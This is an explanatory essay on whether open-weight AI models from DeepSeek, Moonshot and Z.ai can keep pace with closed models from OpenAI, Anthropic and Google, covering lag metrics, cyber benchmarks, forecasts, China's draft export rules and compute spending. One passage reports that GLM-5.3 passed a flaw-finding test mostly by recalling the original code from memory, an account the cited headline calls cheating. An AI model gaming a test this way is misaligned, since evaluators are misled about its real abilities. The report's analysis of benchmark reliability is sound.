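# Could technical breakthroughs or closed labs' resources upset the balance between open and closed AI?

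## Open and closed AI models, and how the gap between them is measured

Some companies that build large AI models publish them as files that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Others keep the files and sell access over the internet. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (known as Z.ai outside China) publish theirs. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The best downloadable model has usually trailed the best closed one by some months, but estimates made in 2026 alone range from about two months to about ten. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measure, so any argument about whether the gap could suddenly change has to start with how it is measured.

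### Weights, training and compute

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by a vast number of connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned, so copying a finished model means copying a file of numbers. This costs almost nothing compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

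Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and the network picks up general knowledge by learning the patterns in them. This stage uses the most computation, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result. In one method, reinforcement learning, the developer has the model try tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A different method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself improve on the best models, but it can spread their abilities cheaply, even when their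 weights are secret.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, run it, or do the experiments that precede training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.5 is about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a tenth as much.

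### Open weights and open source

An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the practical consequences. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options if it releases the weights. In exchange, users of an open model can run it without sending data to the developer, and nobody else can change or switch off their copy.

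An open model is not necessarily open source. In ordinary software, open source means that people receive the human-readable code behind a program, so they can study and rebuild it. A model's weights are more like the finished program, because people can run them but can't tell from them how they were made. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, approved a definition for AI in October 2024. As its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* summarises the definition, a developer must release the weights, the code used to build and train the system, the code that produced the dataset, and either the training data or enough detail to reproduce it. Very few prominent releases come near this standard. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none supplied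 the required account of its data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Licences vary too. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Alibaba released a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but put commercial restrictions on the large one. Permission to run a model is also of limited use without the hardware. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests serving the model on 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that, on Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. Published comparisons of open and closed models nearly always use the largest open model, running in a data centre.

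### Months behind and points behind

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. People describe an open model's distance from the frontier in two ways and often switch between them. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on the same day.

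In symbols, let *o(t)* be the best open score on day *t*, let *c(t)* be the best closed score that day, and let *T(s)* be the first day on which a closed model scored *s* or more. Then

lag(*t*) = *t* − *T*(*o(t)*)

gap(*t*) = *c(t)* − *o(t)*

These two quantities behave quite differently, as a calculation by the machine-learning writer and researcher Sebastian Raschka shows. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open release, Raschka compared the date the weights became public with the date the first closed model with an equal or higher score became publicly available. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September.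 By 3 December, when Raschka published, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The lag grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed, not because of anything Anthropic did. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, its score was still 337, and the lag was still counted from 1 September. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then drops. If every closed developer had shut down in November, the figure on 3 December would still have been 93.

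The capability gap changes only when a model is released, however much time passes. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which put the gap at 31 points. A new closed model that scored 400 would have roughly doubled the gap without changing the lag. A claim that open models have "fallen further behind" could therefore mean that the gap has widened or that the lag has grown.

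Because the lag has a sawtooth shape, two analysts can also correctly report different lags for the same period. Suppose that each new best open model arrives 64 days behind, and that a new one comes every 60 days. An analyst who measures the lag only on release days gets 64 days, while one who averages it over every day gets 64 plus half of 60, or 94. Raschka's list of past releases uses release-day lags: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, in December 2026.

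Analysts can also disagree about whether the lag ends when an open model is announced or when its weights are released. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 before its weights were public. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in July. Measuring to the announcement gives a shorter lag than measuring, as Raschka does, to the date people can download the weights.

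### Estimates from general tests

The most cited estimates of the gap come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into a single number. In October 2025, Epoch compared the best open and closed scores over the period since January 2023. Open models took an average of three and a half months to match the best closed score, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded this to three months in its headline. The best open score was on average 7 points below the best closed score at the same time, with an interval from 0 to 14.

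In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May of that year and found a gap of four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11). This time, for each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models that spring, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148 to 159. To test for significance, Epoch re-estimated all the scores many times on resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the trials. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the gap grew from four months to six.

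The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The method changed between the two estimates, the later figure lies well inside the earlier interval, and the choice of catch-up rule changes the estimate by more than the one-month rise. Readers also cannot convert the 8-point gap into months. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lenient catch-up rule and the uneven pace of frontier progress can explain why the estimated lag is only four months.

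Points on one scale also say nothing about points on another. Mozilla's figures, as given in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, have the closed lead at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, close to zero in February 2025 after DeepSeek-R1, and 3.3 by July 2026. Those are percentage points averaged over leading benchmarks, and they are not comparable with Epoch's index points or Raschka's. (Mozilla's separate fit to data on task length gives a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch's.)

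### Estimates for particular skills

A single capability score hides differences between skills. Analysts have measured hacking more closely than any other skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

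Government testers at AISI had measured a somewhat shorter gap in the summer. They gave models 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Together, the two tests put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underrated the open models.

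The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the same open model, GLM-5.2, and also matched it to Opus 4.6 on hacking. But it placed GLM-5.2's overall capability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On those results, open models were about four months behind on cyber and six months behind in general, whereas Epoch's figures show a longer lag on cyber. Epoch's cyber estimate used a later open model and different tests, and it came after an unusually large jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026. These results are not enough to conclude that open models are especially good or bad at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

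### Public and private tests

The longest estimates come from tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, put open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. The analysis gathered about 110 such crossings. In both groups of tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has lengthened since.

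One likely cause of the difference is that public test questions leak into training data, which inflates a model's score. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination. A developer can also tune a model towards well-known tests without copying their questions, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. Open developers have a motive to do so, since public scores are the main advertisement for a free model.

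Researchers at the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original file can spot what someone has altered. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the memory is in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the finding shows how a public test can mislead, but not whether such tests overstate the abilities of open models more than those of closed ones.

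Part of the difference has more mundane explanations. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private test questions from the developer, and a careless host can degrade a model's performance. All three reasoning tests in the 17-benchmark comparison were private, so a weakness at reasoning would look the same as a weakness on unseen questions. Closed developers had some access to the material in two families of private tests, which may have inflated their scores. The threshold method counts every threshold a new open model crosses, including easy ones that closed models passed long before, which lengthens the average gap. Private tests probably better show how a model handles unfamiliar work, but eight to ten months looks closer to the upper end of the plausible range than to the middle.

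### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every estimate above compares open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Developers have working models before they sell them, and some they never sell. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own figure may be too small. Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased, with no index score.

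If a company has a model with a given score *d* days before the public can use it, an open model that matches that score *L* days after the public release is *L* + *d* days behind. Since *d* cannot be negative, the public lag *L* is a lower bound on the real lag. Nobody outside the companies knows *d*, and it can vary. If closed developers began holding models back for longer, the public lag could stay flat, or even shrink, while the real lag grew.

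In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software against attack, though the model's existence was public. It was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and "strong" does not necessarily mean equal to Mythos Preview. But a comparison limited to models on general sale would exclude Mythos Preview, even though it was the model that made people worry about the lag.

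The bound corrects for only one error, and others, such as poor hosting of an open model, increase the measured lag. Open developers also hold finished models back before publishing. Moonshot's own delay should be subtracted when estimating how far its engineers trail Anthropic's, but not when estimating when the public will be able to download a given capability.

### What would count as overturning the balance

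Open models currently trail closed ones by several months, though the lag changes with each release. This balance would be upset if the lag kept growing, if open models stopped being competitive, or if they overtook closed ones.

Showing that the lag is growing requires comparing it at successive open-model releases, using the same index and rule, because it grows between releases anyway. The evidence so far is mixed. Raschka's release-day figures for the best open models go up and down, the 17-benchmark comparison shows the lag growing since early 2025, and AISI found it shrinking on cyber. Even a constant lag can matter more if closed models improve faster. If the closed frontier gains two points a month, a four-month lag equals eight points, and if that pace doubles, it equals sixteen.

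If open models dropped out of the race instead, developers near the frontier would stop releasing them, and the lag would grow by a day every day. This could happen without any technical failure if developers able to build such models chose to keep the weights private. Meta has already moved from its downloadable Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. RedMonk's survey, as reported by @IT, found that Moonshot had tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights was getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. Even so, 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks were open in some form.

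To take the lead, an open model would have to outscore every closed model across a broad range of tests, have its weights available for download, and stay ahead for longer than a closed developer takes to release its next model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 topped a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026. However, the leaderboard covered only one skill, and the model's weights were not yet available. On a general index, open models came closest in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B tied the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, within the margin of error, according to Epoch AI. The tie lasted seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

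## Four expectations about the balance, and who holds them

Forecasts of how far open models will lag behind closed ones differ mostly over what causes the lag. People who attribute it to money expect it to grow with the largest companies' budgets, while those who attribute it to the time it takes to copy a known result expect it to stay about the same. Others think extra spending will eventually buy too little improvement to matter, and a fourth group thinks a new method could make the spending irrelevant. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argued for parts of the first two views within a few months of each other.

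### Closed developers pull away

The case starts with revenue. Interconnects (2026) argued early in the year that coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code to carry out a whole job, had created the first large market where customers keep paying much more for the best model. Lambert wrote that he would pay $2,000 a month for his agent. A closed developer can spend that income on compute, researchers and data to build a better model, which brings in more income. It can also tune the model, its surrounding software and the machines that run it to work together, while the makers of an open model have to allow for many different set-ups. Once a model's weights are public, hosting companies compete to serve it, which pushes the price down.

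Besides revenue, customers give closed developers tasks for reinforcement learning. People who use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex bring real tasks every working day. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. Developers don't receive these tasks or this feedback from users who run a model on their own machines.

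Secrecy then protects the lead. Companies usually use a closed model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and a rival can use the same API to collect answers for distillation. Interconnects expects closed developers to release their best models through APIs later than they do now, partly to prevent this and partly to save scarce computing capacity for more profitable uses. Meanwhile, a developer could use its unreleased model to help research the next one. In its strongest form, the argument is that money, data, secrecy and AI-assisted research reinforce one another, so a lead of months becomes a lead of years.

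Lambert himself expects Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google to form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing, but he thinks it "overblown" to claim that self-improving AI will give them an unassailable advantage. The argument also depends on the leading open developers being Chinese and short of chips, which could change. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), American export controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. A rich American company that published its weights would not be held back by those controls.

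### The lag persists but stays bounded

Every four to six months, a new open model sets off claims that open models have never been closer to the frontier. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought these claims were exaggerated. In February, he estimated that open models were about six months behind and that the gap was steady. He thought that by far the most likely outcome was that they would remain six to nine months behind. That range is toward the long end of published estimates. He suspected that tuning for public benchmarks made open models look stronger than they were.

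On this view, followers keep up because they are pursuing results that others have already shown to be possible. They can distil the best closed model on sale. In programming, they also have plenty of public code and tasks that a computer can check. Lambert also wonders whether performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. If every tenfold increase in compute raises performance by one step, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute stays one step behind, however much compute they both have.

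Open models never fully catch up with closed ones, because each new closed model can do some valuable task that earlier models couldn't. Distillation also helps open models less than it used to, because the teacher model's capability matters less in reinforcement learning.

By the middle of the year, Lambert was surprised that closed developers' lead had not grown, especially from the second half of 2025 onwards, even though they had far more compute for training and research. He still expected the American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, partly because users' tasks were becoming more valuable for training. He also thought that Chinese open developers would begin to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that this would show in their models three to nine months later. Most of the period that would test this prediction therefore falls in 2027.

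His surprise counts against the first view, because closed developers already had the compute and secrecy that were supposed to widen their lead, and the lead stayed the same. This evidence is weaker if the benchmarks miss part of the difference between open and closed models, as Lambert thinks they do. He finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. If he is right, the lead could have grown somewhat without anyone measuring it.

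### Capabilities converge

Lambert rejects the idea that open models will catch up completely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the most developed argument for a similar idea. It compares a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Cheaper chips and better methods help both, but each further multiplication of compute improves a model by less than the one before. The big spender's lead therefore widens for some years, peaks and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing exponentially.

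They argue that a model trained to predict human text has a fixed target. Predicting text takes a finite range of abilities, and as models grow, the abilities they have left to learn become narrower and rarer. On this argument, money can buy only a temporary lead. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period in which a few organisations have much better models than everyone else and could work out safeguards before such models become widespread.

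They also acknowledge that their argument might fail in some cases. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that models generate themselves) allow a model to learn things that no human text contains, so the target is no longer fixed, and they are unsure whether their result still holds. This exception is awkward because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Contests are another exception. A tiny difference in speed can decide a footrace, and a slightly better model might beat a slightly worse one nearly every time if the two were attacking and defending the same computer network. Interconnects adds that if scores did reach a ceiling, closed developers would compete on speed and energy use instead.

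A "meek" model in this argument is a cheap one, and its owner might still keep it closed. For open models, the argument implies only that many more organisations could afford to build a good one, which makes it more likely that one of them will release its model openly.

### A small group finds something better

The views above assume that developers will keep building roughly the kind of system they build now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in 2025 that the most powerful AI will be a different kind. His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists largely of one structure repeated about a hundred million times, and its design has to fit into a small genome. The same design, unaltered, let people invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple general method of learning exists. He thinks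 that someone will eventually find it, and that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, do not have it and never will.

Byrnes expects the method to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability and run it at human speed. Training it would take about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2022. Once the method did anything impressive, making it far more capable than humans would take perhaps 30 person-years of further work at most, done within two years or much less. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and reaching the frontier would no longer depend on having a giant data centre. He tends to say that all this is 5 to 25 years away, without much confidence in either number.

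A natural objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which could have appeared years before they did. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which had long gone unproved despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI, which fits less well with his premise that language models will remain useful research aids, much like other software, and won't discover the new method themselves. If they do discover it, the companies with the strongest closed models have the best chance of being first.

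The hardware estimate is even shakier. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to a one-byte weight, the weights would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Byrnes would answer that the comparison rests on a mistaken view of what the brain computes, but no working system has yet shown that he is right.

If Byrnes is right about all of this, the method he expects would favour small groups but not necessarily open models. The early work would probably be public, since the researchers he has in mind build toy models and post their papers and code. But he thinks a group could pass human ability while still testing, before it had released anything, and that worries about safety or ethics could delay a release further. The group would also have strong commercial reasons to keep its system secret. The secret would be hard to keep,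 though, because the groundwork would already be public and rebuilding the system would take only a few chips and a few person-years. On his premises, the most likely sequence is a brief but enormous closed lead, followed by independent copies, some of them open. Even that assumes the first system does not stop the others from appearing, which Byrnes fears it could.

Lambert allows for a milder version. He thinks open models could win through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge specialist models or a hundredfold cut in the cost of training, though he considers predicting one closer to science fiction than to science. He thinks this is most likely to happen in China, because developers there build on one another's published work. They routinely publish, which answers the doubt about Byrnes's small group, but closed companies could then read about the innovation and apply it with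 more compute.

### Every forecast depends on who publishes

All four views assume that some developers will publish their models or that they will refuse to. Closed developers can pull away only if they, and anyone who catches up with them, keep their weights private. The lag stays bounded only if capable followers keep giving their models away. Cheap models near the frontier don't help people who want to download one if the owners sell access instead. A company or a ministry can therefore change the best open score by deciding whether models are released, even if engineers' knowledge of how to build them stays the same.

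Meta has changed course twice in eighteen months. It released its Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025), but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Then in August 2026 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and on 15 October it published an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, or weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a few companies should not have advanced AI to themselves. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, because outsiders can modify it, and says the model passed the company's release criteria. A more capable successor might not pass them, and Meta could then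 keep it closed.

OpenAI has also moved both away from openness and back toward it. It made its models proprietary after Microsoft invested $1 billion. After GPT-2 in 2019, it published no language model's weights for more than five years. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time* quotes the company as saying their training drew on techniques from its most advanced internal systems. So a closed developer can pass on some of what it has learned while keeping its best model private.

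Amazon's Ergo is harder to reconcile with the view that money favours the closed side. Amazon released the weights on 1 December 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use. It built the model in about six months, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports. On a different coding test, DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%. Amazon can make money from a model it gives away because it rents out computers, designs its own AI chips and sells access to Ergo running on them. A company that depends on model subscriptions cannot easily do this.

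Raschka's figures for December illustrate how much these choices matter. If only American companies had published weights, Ergo would have been the best open model and the lag would have been about 175 days instead of 93, even though every lab would have been just as capable. Anthropic could also have eliminated the lag at once by posting the weights of Claude Fable 5.2.

### China's proposed limits

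Since the strongest open models are Chinese, the Chinese government's policy could change the lag more than any single company's. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's top models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times). Two of the three unnamed sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

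Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, pointed out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that any limit would have to apply to later releases. He suggested watching for companies that stop publishing their best models, or for open models released with restrictions required by the government. Alibaba had already withheld its top model that spring, but Webster took this to be a business decision because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had kept publishing.

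The ministry published draft rules on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that crossed any one of three lines:

- 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about five times what the largest Chinese models had used;
- 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models already exceeded, Kimi K3 among them;
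- a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

The last would have the most effect, because it could cover almost any open model that mattered to the lag. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough to qualify.

The ministry softened this by promising simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempting technology that is already public. But the draft also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to publish a model's weights but not to sell foreigners access to the model, so keeping it closed would be easier. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

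The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. A temporary duty to register exports has applied since October, but it did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But that release is weak evidence about what will happen later. ChinaTalk notes that the draft exempts whatever is already public, which gives companies a reason to release models before the rules become final.

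Shakeel Hashim made the bolder prediction in July, arguing in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* that Chinese companies would stop publishing frontier weights "rather soon". He thought their models would probably be able to do serious damage in cyberattacks within six months, which would give Beijing the same reasons for caution as Washington. The record since then is mixed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot did publish theirs, but first reduced the models' ability to attack computer systems. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Webster's first sign has appeared, and so has something like his second, though Ding and Anderson do not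 report that officials ordered the changes. If companies routinely reduce hacking ability before release, open models could fall much further behind in hacking while their lag on general tests barely changes.

Lambert doubts that any one government can end open releases. He argues in Interconnects that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so if one country banned such models, another would eventually train and publish them. That could still take a long time. In December 2026 the nearest substitute for a Chinese model was Ergo, which was nearly three months further behind.

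### Where the views part

A closed lead can therefore appear without any breakthrough, and a rich developer can erase one by publishing. So the lag is a poor guide to which of the four views is right, and the technical disagreements need separate evidence.

The clearest disagreement is over budgets. Those who expect closed developers to pull away think higher spending will keep producing a lead, while Gundlach and colleagues think the lead it produces will shrink. Byrnes believes a new method could make a small budget sufficient, but such a method might equally work better with more compute, which would benefit the largest companies most. Perpetual catch-up, in which followers stay months behind, is possible only if they can learn or rediscover the leaders' methods within that time. It is also unsettled whether AI that does AI research would multiply an early lead or help followers nearly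 as much. If no open developer can afford a large enough data centre, the balance will depend heavily on whether many owners could pool their computers over the internet to train a competitive model.

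## Whether larger budgets will keep buying a lead

The developers of the best closed models spend far more than most developers of open ones, and by some measures the gap grew sharply in 2026. Extra spending keeps a company ahead only if it continues to produce better models and the improvement matters to users. The spending is now fairly well documented because several of these companies have sold shares to the public or are preparing to.

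### The spending gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are both Chinese companies that publish most of their models.

In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic reported a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. In the same six months, MiniMax (2026) reported spending $296.9 million on all research and development. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan, or about $310 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Anthropic's estimated compute bill for training,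 research and internal use was therefore nearly ten times the two companies' combined spending on research and development.

The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a ratio of about 3.5. Over the year, Anthropic's figure grew fivefold, MiniMax's 2.4-fold, and Zhipu's by 37%. Some of Anthropic's increase may come from staff using Claude in their daily work, which the estimate does not separate from training.

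In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth at fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Spending has grown faster than the amount of computation, though. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion for capacity rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity under its long contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

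Spending cannot quadruple every year for long. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September, about 1.75 times the third quarter's annualized spending. Anthropic can sign more contracts, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

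The supply of chips may be a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of 16 million in operation worldwide. These companies can add chips faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it, but once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

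The two sides differ as much in revenue as in spending. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, which would have been enough to cover Anthropic's compute for about twelve days.

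Large technology companies can also build open models, and China's are slightly narrowing the gap in capital spending relative to their American counterparts. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) cites an estimate that large American technology companies will raise their capital spending from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, while their Chinese counterparts will go from $57 billion to $118 billion. The American total would fall from 7.5 times the Chinese total to 6.7 times. Much of this money builds data centres for customers, so the figures are a better guide to what a company like Alibaba could afford to spend on its own models than to what it does spend on them.

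### Experiments, people and practice tasks

Developers use very little of their research compute to train the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for two Chinese companies and OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took the Chinese companies' total research compute from their stock-exchange documents and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the cost of training each released model from the FLOP required, the rental price of chips, and the share of the chips' capacity that training runs use.

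| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes before they risk an expensive run on it. These shares of spending are rough. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

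OpenAI spent around 15 times as much money as MiniMax on final runs and around 40 times as much on everything else. Its financial advantage was mostly that it could try ideas that might fail. A competitor that can find out which ideas worked doesn't have to pay to test the others, so Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but the difference nearly disappears when its Hailuo video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but their accounts give little sign that followers have been able to skip the experiments.

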